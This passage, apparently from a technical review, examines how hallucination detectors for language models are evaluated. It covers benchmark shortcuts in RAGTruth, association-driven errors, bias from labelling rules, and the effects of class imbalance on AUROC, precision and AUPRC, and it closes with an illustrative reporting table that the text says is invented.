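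*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 18,000 responses from six models to ordinary prompts. Human annotators marked the passages that the supplied documents did not support. The models answered everyday questions from web passages, summarized news, and wrote overviews of businesses from structured data. The data for this last task, called data-to-text, was in JSON, a format that places labels and values between brackets. Hallucinations appeared in 69% of the data-to-text responses, compared with 29% for questions and about 30% for summaries.

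Dubanowska and colleagues found that this difference accounts for most of the success of ReDeEP, then the leading detector on RAGTruth. ReDeEP measures how much a model attends to the supplied text and how much its feed-forward layers add from memory. The table gives ReDeEP's AUROC on each task and on all three together.

| Model | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
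| Llama-2-7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 |

For every model, the detector's score on all tasks combined is higher than its score on any single task. That can happen only if the detector gains from comparing responses from different tasks, for instance by rating data-to-text responses higher whether or not they are accurate.

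Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that labels every data-to-text response a hallucination and every other response faithful. In the published counts for Llama-2-7B, annotators found hallucinations in 888 of its 1,033 data-to-text responses and 944 of its 1,932 other responses. The rule therefore catches 888 of 1,832 hallucinated responses (48%) and wrongly flags 145 of 1,133 faithful ones (13%). For a yes/no rule, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, which is about 0.68 here. On the test portion of RAGTruth, they measured an AUROC of 0.712 for the rule, compared with 0.704 for the detector SAPLMA and 0.733 and 0.746 for two versions of the detector ReDeEP.

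A probe can easily learn this shortcut. A logistic regression on the model's last layer detected the JSON task with an AUROC of 1.0.

This may also explain why almost every method failed on RAGTruth in *PARALLAX*. Its sample consists of news and question answering, and 153 of the 500 answers (about 31%) are in the smaller class. That share is much closer to the hallucination rates for questions and summaries than to the 43% for the whole corpus. If the sample left out data-to-text, the detectors lacked their most useful signal. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their results include one at 0.39 and one at 0.78. The 0.78 is worth replicating and came from a probe that measures how much activations vary across ten sampled answers.

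With the task shortcut removed, a logistic regression trained on Llama-2-7B's activations still performed above chance, with an AUROC of 0.69 on questions, 0.66 on data-to-text and 0.64 on summaries. On SQuAD, its AUROC fell to 0.514, from 0.795 over all RAGTruth tasks, and the other four methods scored between 0.485 and 0.552. RAGTruth labels a true statement as a hallucination if the documents don't mention it, so these detectors learned a different target from one trained on trivia. Their failure on SQuAD is more a reason to examine benchmarks carefully than evidence of how a detector will perform on BioASQ.

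Dubanowska and colleagues recommend that researchers first define a hallucination precisely and then take five steps:

1. Compare the detector with naive rules based on features of the training set.
2. Compare it with simple linear probes.
3. Train or tune it on one dataset and test it on another, even if it needs no labels.
4. Check that it obeys logic. A detector that rates a statement as true should rate its negation as false. They cite work in which SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance after researchers negated the test sentences.
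5. Have it point out which part of an answer is wrong.

The H-Neurons study meets the third recommendation. It also meets part of the second by including random neurons, but it doesn't include a naive rule, such as one based on answer length or question type.

### Learned associations

A more troublesome shortcut can arise inside the language model. If most people in the training data with surnames ending in "-kov" come from Russia, the model may predict that an unfamiliar person called Petkov does too. It then gives some wrong answers with the same confidence as correct ones.

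Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created such associations deliberately. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, including birth city, university and employer, and trained small language models on texts about some of them. Each surname had a matching value for an attribute. With probability ρ a person received that value, and otherwise a random one. If there are K possible values, the surname predicts the right one with probability

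$$P = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

With 50 cities, P is 0.02 when ρ = 0 and about 0.90 when ρ = 0.9.

They tested a linear probe, an attention score and three measures of the model's uncertainty. Some of these detected hallucinations well at ρ = 0, but their AUROC fell sharply as ρ rose to 0.9. The same happened when they taught the invented facts to SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as ρ increased, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

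A better probe might not help if the model never learned the relevant fact. Suppose a model has seen nothing about two people called Petkov, one born in Moscow and the other in Lagos, and their first names give no clue to their birthplaces. It answers "Moscow" for both. The model has no information that distinguishes the two, so nothing in its activations can reveal which answer is false. This limit applies to any detector that depends on the model alone. If the model did see the right answer in training but the association between the surname and Moscow overrode it, a probe might still find a trace of the fact.

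Wang, Dong and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger models with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured how strongly the things named in the question and in the model's answer go together on Wikipedia:

$$J = \frac{\text{articles that mention both}}{\text{articles that mention either}}$$

For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector did worse as J increased, and most were barely above chance on the fifth of questions with the highest J. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 also gave more confident and more consistent answers when J was high. This part of the study shows only a correlation, and questions with a high J may differ in other ways.

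Biomedicine has many associations of this kind. For example, drugs with names ending in "-olol" are usually beta blockers, but stanozolol is an anabolic steroid. A model that relied on the ending would be right about most unfamiliar drugs with such names and confidently wrong about a few. A trivia-trained detector would probably miss those errors, even if it did well on BioASQ overall.

### Failed recall or false answer

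If detectors miss errors that come from strong associations, they may be measuring whether the model has recalled something rather than whether its answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue for this explanation in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* A model with no information about Brenda Johnston may answer "Portland" when asked where she was born. It may answer "Chicago" for Barack Obama because his name and the city's often occur together. Both answers are false, but only the one about Obama draws on something the model has learned about him.

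The researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 incomplete sentences based on Wikidata, an open database of facts. To sort the false answers, they blocked the model's attention from the name of the person in each sentence to the end of the sentence and measured how much its predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated if it was not. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

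They then trained detectors to distinguish each type of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROC.

| What the detector uses | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
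| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

All five methods detect unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. Even page views, which require no access to the model, reach 0.87 on Llama's unassociated errors. Much of what a probe detects in those errors could therefore be the subject's obscurity.

An ordinary test would hide the weakness. Associated errors make up 16% of Llama's errors. Suppose a detector scores 0.93 on unassociated errors and is reduced to guessing on associated ones. Its overall AUROC would be

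$$0.84 \times 0.93 + 0.16 \times 0.50 \approx 0.86$$

which most studies would report as a success. The users most affected would be those who ask about well-known subjects. Among the most popular subjects, associated errors were 14% of all answers and unassociated errors 34%, so the detector would be guessing on nearly three in ten errors. Among the least popular, associated errors were only 1% of answers.

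Some of this result follows from how the errors were sorted. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, so a detector that treats weak dependence as a warning sign is bound to miss it. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their attention results partly reflect the sorting, but they found the same pattern when they corrupted the hidden states directly. The hidden state at the last token scores 0.69 and 0.63 on associated errors, which suggests that it contains a little information besides recall.

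In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions in which a description fits two similar scientists except for one decisive fact. One question describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its low-thinking setting, chose the wrong scientist 24% of the time. In 61% of those cases it answered both separate questions correctly, so it knew the relevant facts but didn't use them.

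The table shows results for detectors tested on Llama-3.1-8B's answers. The middle column covers all the questions, and the last column covers only those where the model knew both facts.

| Detector | All questions | Both facts known |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| Mid-layer hidden-state probe | 0.646 | 0.730 |
| ICR Probe | 0.569 | 0.573 |
| SelfCheckGPT (compares sampled answers) | 0.580 | 0.593 |
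| SeSE (measures uncertainty) | 0.552 | 0.560 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.528 | 0.518 |

The low scores fit the idea that detectors struggle when a model makes errors despite having the relevant knowledge. But if the detectors detected only missing knowledge, they should have done worse when the model had knowledge of both facts, whereas five of the six did slightly better. This could still fit the recall explanation if a model can recall a fact when asked directly but not while comparing two people.

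The difficulty may also depend on the detector. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, a detector based on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.894 on similar questions about scientists with a Llama model. Hu and colleagues got by far their best result, 0.987, from a program that compared the answer with full profiles of both scientists. That program was given the decisive facts, so comparing it with the other detectors isn't fair, but its result shows how much easier the task becomes with outside evidence.

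Failed recall is useful to detect. Most of Llama's errors in the Wikidata experiment were unassociated, and a doctor would want to know when a model had recalled nothing relevant. Failed recall could also explain why detectors transfer successfully, since a model can fail to recall facts about genes as well as films. Gao and colleagues did not separate unassociated errors from other errors, so H-Neurons could be a general sign of failed recall and have little to do with falsehood.

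### What the labels reward

A detector can also learn the mistakes of the program that labelled its training answers. ROUGE-L, a common labelling score, combines precision (the share of the answer's words that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that match the answer):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a model answers the question about Baum's house with "Ozcot", the score is 1. If it answers "L. Frank Baum called his Hollywood home Ozcot", only one of the eight words matches, so precision is 1/8, recall is 1 and the score is 0.22. Many studies use a cut-off of 0.3, so they would label the full sentence a hallucination.

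ROUGE tends to penalize long answers, so a detector that tracks length will look better than it is. *The Illusion of Progress* found that the mean and spread of answer lengths could match or beat much more elaborate detectors, including semantic entropy. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with labels from a model judge. The paper reports this as a 45.9% fall, which is a percentage of the lower score. The fall is 31% of the original score and 76% of the detector's original advantage over guessing. On Llama's TriviaQA answers, the same change in labels raised perplexity's AUROC from 0.733 to 0.789.

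Model judges make different mistakes. Valjakka and colleagues found that a judge prompted to reject anything the reference doesn't mention marks down correct answers that add true details.

The rule used to label answers can greatly change which ones count as hallucinations. Among 300 answers from Mistral-7B, a human annotator found 153 hallucinations. GPT-5.4 flagged 297 with the strict prompt, including 144 false alarms. With a prompt that asked about factual correctness, it flagged 176, with 40 false alarms and 17 misses. Claude Opus 4.7's labels changed much less between the two prompts, so a judge's ability alone doesn't determine how it interprets an ambiguous instruction. After the researchers tuned ROUGE's cut-off, which ended up at 0.07 or lower, its errors were mostly missed hallucinations. In Llama-3-8B's answers, it missed 68 of the 134 hallucinations and raised 25 false alarms.

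Valjakka and colleagues also removed the extra details from answers and had a judge apply the strict rule again. The judge then wrongly flagged 23.2% of correct answers, down from 52.9%. A probe trained on the original labels could therefore have improved its accuracy on them by detecting how much a model elaborates.

### What a test from TriviaQA to BioASQ rules out

Successful transfer to BioASQ counts against shortcuts peculiar to trivia, but not against those that both sets share. The table sorts the shortcuts accordingly.

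| Feature | What happens to it on BioASQ | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hints that quiz writers leave in questions | Mostly disappears | The transfer test itself |
| Style of false answers written on instruction | Absent from both sets, since the model writes its own answers | No check needed |
| Question type | Can become a new clue | Score factoid questions separately |
| Failed recall | Remains | Report associated and unassociated errors separately |
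| Length and form of the answer | Remains if the prompts are alike | Compare true and false answers of equal length |
| Mistakes in labelling | Remain if the labelling rule is the same | Have an expert relabel a sample |

Shared labelling mistakes can produce what looks like perfect transfer. Suppose half of a model's answers are long and half are short, and half of each group are true. A labelling program marks every long answer as false and judges the short ones correctly. Of 100 answers, it labels 75 as hallucinations, 50 of them long, and 25 as correct, all of them short. A detector that uses only length gets an AUROC of

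$$\frac{50}{75} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{25}{75} \approx 0.83$$

If the same program labels the answers on TriviaQA and BioASQ, the detector can score 0.83 on both, even if it would score 0.50 with accurate labels.

Actual labelling rules are less extreme, and their biases differ. String matching favors long answers because they are more likely to contain the reference, whereas ROUGE penalizes them. A detector that relied on length could transfer between two sets labelled by string matching but rank answers backwards on a set labelled with ROUGE.

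Changing the labelling rule along with the subject would make the test harder for a detector to pass without detecting falsehood. A researcher could train the detector on TriviaQA with string-matched labels and score it on BioASQ factoid answers that a biomedical expert had judged for factual correctness. The expert would have to accept synonyms and correct extra details, and check every answer, including those that string matching had marked correct.

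## How class imbalance changes the reported scores

A labelling rule also affects prevalence, the share of answers in a test set that count as hallucinations. Among the Mistral-7B answers that Valjakka and colleagues studied, GPT-5.4's strict prompt raised prevalence from 51% to 99%. Prevalence also depends on how much the model knows and which questions the researcher keeps. Some scores change with prevalence even when the detector stays the same.

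### One detector at several prevalences

Let π be the prevalence of hallucinations, r the recall (the share of hallucinations that the detector catches) and s the share of correct answers that it passes. The false-alarm rate is 1 − s. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations.

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi r + (1-\pi)s, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{r+s}{2}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)(1-s)}$$

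Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and passes 70% of correct answers. If 208 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, it catches 166 of them and wrongly flags 238 of the 792 correct answers, so only 41% of its warnings are right.

The table applies the formulas to the same detector at five prevalences. The rates 0.208 and 0.573 are the lowest and highest among the four models in *Readable but Not Controllable*, and 0.018 is Llama-3.1's rate on one of that study's question sets. The third column gives the accuracy of a detector that always returns the more common verdict.

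| Prevalence | Accuracy | Always the common verdict | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.208 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 0.500 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.573 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 1.000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | undefined | 1.00 |

Accuracy hardly changes, because it varies linearly from s to r as prevalence rises from 0 to 1, and s and r are close here. But the accuracy of never issuing a warning rises from 0.5 when the classes are equal to 0.792 at a prevalence of 0.208. The detector's accuracy is useful in the first case, at 0.75, but worse than never issuing a warning in the second, at 0.72.

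Precision changes far more. Written as odds, the formula separates the detector from the test set:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{1-s}$$

A warning from this detector always multiplies the odds of a hallucination by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, so if the odds were tiny before the warning, they are still small after it.

Neither balanced accuracy nor AUROC depends on π. AUROC compares pairs of one false and one correct answer, so duplicating every correct answer would double both the number of pairs and the number ranked correctly, leaving the score unchanged. Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose AUROC partly because it is invariant to class imbalance. Their six test sets range from equal classes to a split of 153 to 347.

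This invariance depends on the added answers being like the existing ones. In practice, prevalence usually differs because the questions or the model differ, so r, s and AUROC can change too.

### The best ranking with the lowest precision

*Readable but Not Controllable* provides a real example. It reports precision at the threshold where each model's detector catches 80% of hallucinations. The false-alarm rates in the table follow from that precision and the published counts. The last column shows what the precision would be if half the answers were false.

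| Model | Prevalence | AUROC | Precision at 80% recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at prevalence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.446 | 0.808 | 66% | 33% | 71% |
| Meditron-7B | 0.557 | 0.796 | 75% | 34% | 70% |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.573 | 0.767 | 74% | 37% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.208 | 0.863 | 47% | 24% | 77% |

Llama-3.1's detector has the best AUROC and the lowest false-alarm rate, but by far the lowest precision. The Berkeley team conclude that Meditron's and PMC-LLaMA's detectors perform best on precision and that Llama-3.1's produces more false positives. Llama-3.1's detector did raise more false alarms than PMC-LLaMA's, about 3,960 to 3,270, but Llama-3.1 gave nearly twice as many correct answers, so its detector had more to flag by mistake. If hallucinations were equally prevalent across the models, precision would rank the four detectors in the same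 order as AUROC.

The low figure still matters to someone using Llama-3.1, because more than half of the warnings would be wrong, but it isn't evidence that the detector is worse than the others.

### Test sets with only one class

If every answer in a test set is a fabrication, as may be the case in NonExist, π is 1 and accuracy equals recall. The example detector scores 80%, about the same as a detector that flags 80% of answers at random, while one that flags every answer scores 100%. AUROC is undefined because there are no correct answers to pair with the fabrications, and balanced accuracy is undefined because calculating s would mean dividing by zero.

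Adding the fabrications to another question set makes AUROC computable, but the result can be badly misleading. Suppose a researcher combines 1,000 fabrications about invented entities with 500 wrong and 500 right trivia answers. The detector gives every fabrication a higher score than any trivia answer, perhaps because it recognizes strange names, and it ranks the trivia answers at random. The pooled AUROC is

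$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 500 \times 1 + 500 \times 500 \times 0.5}{1{,}500 \times 500} \approx 0.83$$

although the detector has no skill on trivia. In general, if fabrications make up a share f of all the hallucinations and always rank on top, the pooled AUROC is f + (1 − f)A, where A is the AUROC on trivia. With 4,500 fabrications instead of 1,000, f would be 0.9 and the same detector would score 0.95. The researcher can therefore get almost any score by choosing how many invented names to add.

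Pooling has a similar effect when each set contains both classes but in different proportions. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, one version of PMC-LLaMA's detector reads the activations at the end of the prompt. Its AUROC on all four medical question sets pooled is 0.766, which is higher than on any of the sets separately (0.571, 0.545, 0.721 and 0.657).

Class imbalance also affects precision. PMC-LLaMA's main detector has a precision of 73.8% when it catches 90% of hallucinations. A rule that flags every answer to a multiple-choice exam question and nothing else would have a precision of 73.5% and catch 94%. For Meditron, the detector has a precision of 73.9% at 90% recall, and the rule has 73.1% at 95%. The detector is clearly better than the rule only for the other two models. For Llama-3.1, the detector's precision is 41% and the rule's is 27%.

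### Why a ranking can transfer when the threshold does not

A probe's threshold depends partly on the prevalence in its training data. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that a well-fitted logistic probe assigns to an answer with activations x are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{f_H(x)}{f_C(x)} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where f_H and f_C measure how common those activations are among hallucinated and correct answers, and π is the training prevalence. If only the prevalence changes, the researcher can correct the scores by replacing the last term. For a probe trained on equal classes and used at a prevalence of 0.208, the term changes from 0 to −1.34, so a score of 0.60 becomes 0.28. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same. Without the correction, a user who wanted to flag only answers that are more likely false than true would have to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.79.

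This correction isn't enough if the activations shift on the new questions, because this can move all the scores up or down by an unknown amount. When Cavus and colleagues tested their BioASQ probe on TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.626 and a balanced accuracy of 0.502. At that balanced accuracy, r and the false-alarm rate differ by only 0.4 percentage points, most likely because nearly all the scores fell on one side of the threshold.

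A rough calculation suggests how much a better threshold would have helped. If the scores in each class follow normal curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{best balanced accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.626 gives d ≈ 0.45 and a best balanced accuracy of about 0.59. Moving the threshold would gain some nine points, but the detector would still be poor, because its ranking is poor.

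The NQ-Open probe's threshold lowered its score much more. Its AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.73, but it scored 0.540. The trivia-trained probe scored 0.781 on BioASQ, close to its possible 0.79 or so. In the H-Neurons study, thresholds set on trivia also worked fairly well on biomedical questions. Thresholds therefore don't always fail, but a user can't know in advance whether one will.

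Resetting a threshold requires labelled answers from the new domain, though fewer than retraining the probe does. To get a false-alarm rate of 10%, a researcher needs only correct answers, and sets the threshold at the score that 10% of them exceed. With 100 correct answers, the real false-alarm rate could be from about 5% to 16%. With 1,000, it would be between about 8% and 12%. Estimating recall at the new threshold also requires a sample of hallucinations.

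### What balancing gains and hides

Gao and colleagues balanced the classes in their NQ-Open and BioASQ tests, so a detector that always gives the same verdict gets only 50% accuracy. Balancing also makes accuracies easier to compare between models and datasets.

With only balanced results, a reader can't tell how often each model hallucinated before balancing, and so can't work out the precision of a warning in use. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how the errors divide between missed hallucinations and false alarms. The probes' mean accuracy on BioASQ was 71.4%. A detector could reach that by catching 90% of hallucinations and passing 53% of correct answers, or by catching 53% and passing 90%. If 20.8% of answers were hallucinations, its precision would be 33% in the first case and 58% in the second. The first detector might suit a doctor who wants to miss as few errors as possible,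 while the second might suit a reviewer who has time to check only a few answers.

Balancing by discarding answers also wastes data when the classes are very unequal. Reporting r and s, or AUROC, on all the answers gives the same protection against trivial detectors.

### What dropping inconsistent questions gains and hides

The filter that Gao and colleagues applied to their training questions requires ten right answers or ten wrong ones. A question that the model answers correctly with probability q each time survives with probability

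$$q^{10} + (1-q)^{10}$$

This is 0.35 for q = 0.9, 0.03 for q = 0.7 and 0.002 for q = 0.5. Such a strict filter is sensible for training, but Cavus and colleagues also filtered their evaluation data, so their scores leave out most of the questions that the model answers inconsistently.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can inflate a detector's score. A model always answers 400 questions correctly, always gets 300 wrong, and gets another 300 right half the time. The detector responds only to how uncertain the model is about each question. Its AUROC is 0.95 between the always-right and always-wrong questions, 0.75 between either of these groups and the mixed one, and 0.50 within the mixed group, where the model is equally uncertain whether it answers correctly or not.

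With one answer per question, there are 450 wrong answers and 550 right ones, which form 247,500 pairs. Weighting each AUROC by its number of pairs, in thousands, gives

$$\frac{120 \times 0.95 + 105 \times 0.75 + 22.5 \times 0.50}{247.5} \approx 0.82$$

The filtered test would give 0.95. Both figures are correct, but only the 0.82 describes what a user would experience. The filter can also change the prevalence by a different amount for each model. Cavus and colleagues started with 2,000 questions per set but do not report how many remained after filtering or how many of those led to hallucinations.

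### Warnings about severe imbalance

*DRIFT* (unrelated to the probe of the same name in *PARALLAX*) is unusual in marking results from badly imbalanced data. It reports the number of correct and wrong answers for each of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and puts an asterisk on three of its AUROCs. The table lists those three and the two closest unmarked cases. The AUROCs are for the version of the detector that reads both the question and the model's answer.

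| Model and dataset | Correct | Wrong | Share correct | AUROC | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, MMLU-Pro | 1,851 | 10,180 | 15.4% | 0.779 | yes |
| Gemma-3-4B, NQ-Open | 5,537 | 18,037 | 23.5% | 0.860 | yes |
| Gemma-3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 3,264 | 8,767 | 27.1% | 0.759 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ-Open | 7,287 | 16,323 | 30.9% | 0.884 | no |
| Gemma-3-4B, WebQuestions | 1,835 | 3,975 | 31.6% | 0.831 | no |

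The study gives no cut-off for "severe" imbalance, but it must lie between 27.1% and 30.9%. The researchers warn that even AUROC should be interpreted cautiously when imbalance is extreme. Their detector did worse on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam set, which they attribute partly to the shortage of correct answers for it to learn from.

The counts don't support that explanation very well. Gemma gave even fewer correct answers on WebQuestions than LLaMA-2 did on MMLU-Pro, yet the detector scored 0.831 there. The detector's score for Gemma on NQ-Open has an asterisk but is still the best of the methods compared on that combination. The researchers' other explanation, that MMLU-Pro has a different format from the three open-ended sets, fits the results better. The published counts are more useful than the asterisks because readers can use them to check whether imbalance explains a score.

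*DRIFT* also reports a measure that depends directly on prevalence, the area under the rejection–accuracy curve (AURAC). The curve shows how accurate the remaining answers are as more of the answers the detector rates least reliable are rejected. A detector that rejected answers at random would have an AURAC equal to the model's accuracy. AURAC on MMLU-Pro was 12.7 points higher with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model than with a 7-billion one, which the researchers take as evidence of stronger detection signals and better-calibrated confidence. AUROC rose too, so some of the gain may come from better detection. But if the larger model got more questions right, AURAC would have risen even without any improvement in the detector.

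A curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected is hard to interpret without a reliable figure for the prevalence of wrong answers. The curve published for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA starts at 85.7% accuracy and reaches 91.6% when the detector rejects a fifth of the answers. But by the study's label counts, the model's accuracy on TriviaQA is 56.7%. The prevalence was therefore either 14% or 43%, and the study doesn't explain the difference.

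### Error margins for 1,000 answers and for 26

For accuracy, recall or any other share p measured on n answers, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 answers and about 17 points with 26. For recall, the margin depends on the number of hallucinations rather than the total number of answers.

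AUROC depends on the size of both classes. With n_H hallucinated and n_C correct answers, a standard approximation for the variance of an AUROC of A is

$$\frac{A(1-A) + (n_H-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (n_C-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_H\,n_C}$$

The margin is 1.96 times the square root of this. The table gives it for an AUROC of 0.80.

| Answers | Hallucinated | Correct | 95% margin |
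|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | ±0.03 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 982 | ±0.12 |
| 26 | 13 | 13 | ±0.17 |
| 26 | 3 | 23 | ±0.31 |

The main problem with using AUROC on imbalanced data is that a small class makes the score noisy, although prevalence doesn't bias it. The size of the rarer class matters most, so a set of 1,000 answers with 18 hallucinations is not much more informative than a balanced set of 26.

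Vaddi and Vaddi's moral test set for Llama-3.1-8B had 26 answers. Their robustness analysis gives an AUROC of 0.753 on this set, with a 95% interval from 0.544 to 0.935. The formula gives almost the same interval if half of the answers were false. The reported interval includes both the 0.805 scored by the probe trained on moral judgments and the 0.876 scored by the probe trained on trivia, so the difference between these scores is not evidence that the trivia-trained probe is better.

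Vaddi and Vaddi computed their interval by bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 new samples from the test answers, each the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed, and recomputed the AUROC for each. The interval is the middle 95% of those values. *Readable but Not Controllable* used the same method on about 21,000 answers per model and got much narrower intervals, such as 0.760 to 0.774 for PMC-LLaMA. Narrow intervals don't correct for pooling, though. The mixture of question sets raises the score, and the interval measures only how much the score would vary with other answers from the same mixture.

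### Precision-recall curves and AUROC

Many researchers recommend precision-recall curves for imbalanced data because AUROC can be high even when most warnings are false. A ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, while a precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. A detector that guesses has an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) equal to the prevalence, so it would score 0.208 on Llama-3.1's medical answers and 0.573 on PMC-LLaMA's. AUPRCs from sets with different prevalences are therefore not comparable.

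McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue against the common belief that AUPRC is the better measure whenever classes are imbalanced. They begin by writing the two areas in a similar form:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[F(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{P(t)}\right]$$

The threshold t is the score of a randomly chosen hallucination, F(t) is the false-alarm rate at that threshold, and P(t) is the share of all answers that score above it. AUROC weights all false alarms equally. AUPRC divides by P(t), which is small near the top of the ranking, so it gives more weight to false alarms there.

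Suppose a detector ranks ten answers and the three hallucinations come second, third and seventh. Swapping the first two answers corrects one mistake, and swapping the sixth and seventh corrects another. Either swap raises AUROC from 0.71 to 0.76. Average precision, a common estimate of AUPRC, rises from 0.53 to 0.70 with the first swap but only to 0.56 with the second. The choice between the two measures therefore depends on which mistakes matter, and McDermott and colleagues conclude that class imbalance alone doesn't determine the choice.

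They also prove that AUPRC can favour groups with high prevalence. If a detector is well calibrated on a group where positives are rare enough, the single correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the other group. In a simulation of two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly chose the best of 15 random reorderings of the scores. Choosing by AUPRC improved the ranking in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC improved both. Evidence from real data is weaker. Across eight combinations of dataset and attribute, the bias towards the high-prevalence group grew with the difference in prevalence, but it was mild, and results were mixed where the difference was small.

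Hallucination researchers often pool question sets whose error rates differ more than these. PMC-LLaMA's error rate was 75% on one medical set and 7% on another. A researcher who used AUPRC to choose between detectors on the pooled answers could pick one that had improved only on the first set. AUPRC also doesn't fix the pooled test of invented entities and trivia, where the detector with no skill on trivia has an AUPRC of about 0.95, compared with 0.75 for guessing.

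McDermott and colleagues found 424 publications that repeat the general claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim. The paper most often cited for it argues that precision-recall *curves* can be more informative under imbalance, which is a different point. A curve lets a user see the precision at a threshold they might choose, whereas the area under it averages over many thresholds that nobody would use.

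AUROC is the better default for comparing detectors before anyone knows how they will be used. McDermott and colleagues also prefer it when missed cases are a serious error, which would include warnings to doctors about false answers. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are the more serious error and there is only one group to consider, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive tests. A system that sends flagged answers to a human expert could be a similar case. But someone deciding whether to deploy a detector needs more than AUROC or AUPRC, because an AUROC of 0.863 does not show that 53% of Llama-3.1's warnings would be false at 80% recall.

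Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is a fairly good measure under class imbalance. It doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are, it describes a threshold that someone might use, and anyone who knows the prevalence of hallucinations in their own data can convert it to precision. The published figures imply that Llama-3.1's detector catches half of the hallucinations with a false-alarm rate of 9%, while PMC-LLaMA's has a false-alarm rate of 21% at the same recall.

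### A model reporting table

Refusals need their own row because the prevalence of hallucinations depends on how the researcher counts them. If a model gives 400 correct answers, 300 wrong ones and 300 refusals, the prevalence is 0.60 when refusals count as hallucinations, 0.43 when they are left out and 0.30 when they count as acceptable.

The numbers below are invented and describe a probe trained on TriviaQA. Each test has 1,000 questions with one answer each, and the scores leave out refusals. For simplicity, the recall intervals ignore uncertainty in the threshold. The row for the unchanged threshold shows whether it transferred. The probe has lower AUROC and recall on BioASQ than on TriviaQA, but its precision is higher because a larger share of the BioASQ answers are false.

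| | TriviaQA, held-out | BioASQ, factoid only | Invented drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 384 | 510 | 700 |
| Correct answers | 576 | 340 | 0 |
| Refusals, not scored | 40 | 150 | 300 |
| Prevalence | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Questions dropped as inconsistent | none | none | none |
| AUROC (95% interval) | 0.82 (0.79–0.85) | 0.75 (0.72–0.78) | undefined |
| Source of the new threshold | 200 other correct TriviaQA answers | 200 other correct BioASQ answers | 200 correct answers about obscure real drugs |
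| Recall at 10% false alarms (95% interval) | 51% (46–56%) | 37% (33–41%) | 62% (58–66%) |
| Precision at that threshold | 77% | 85% | not informative |
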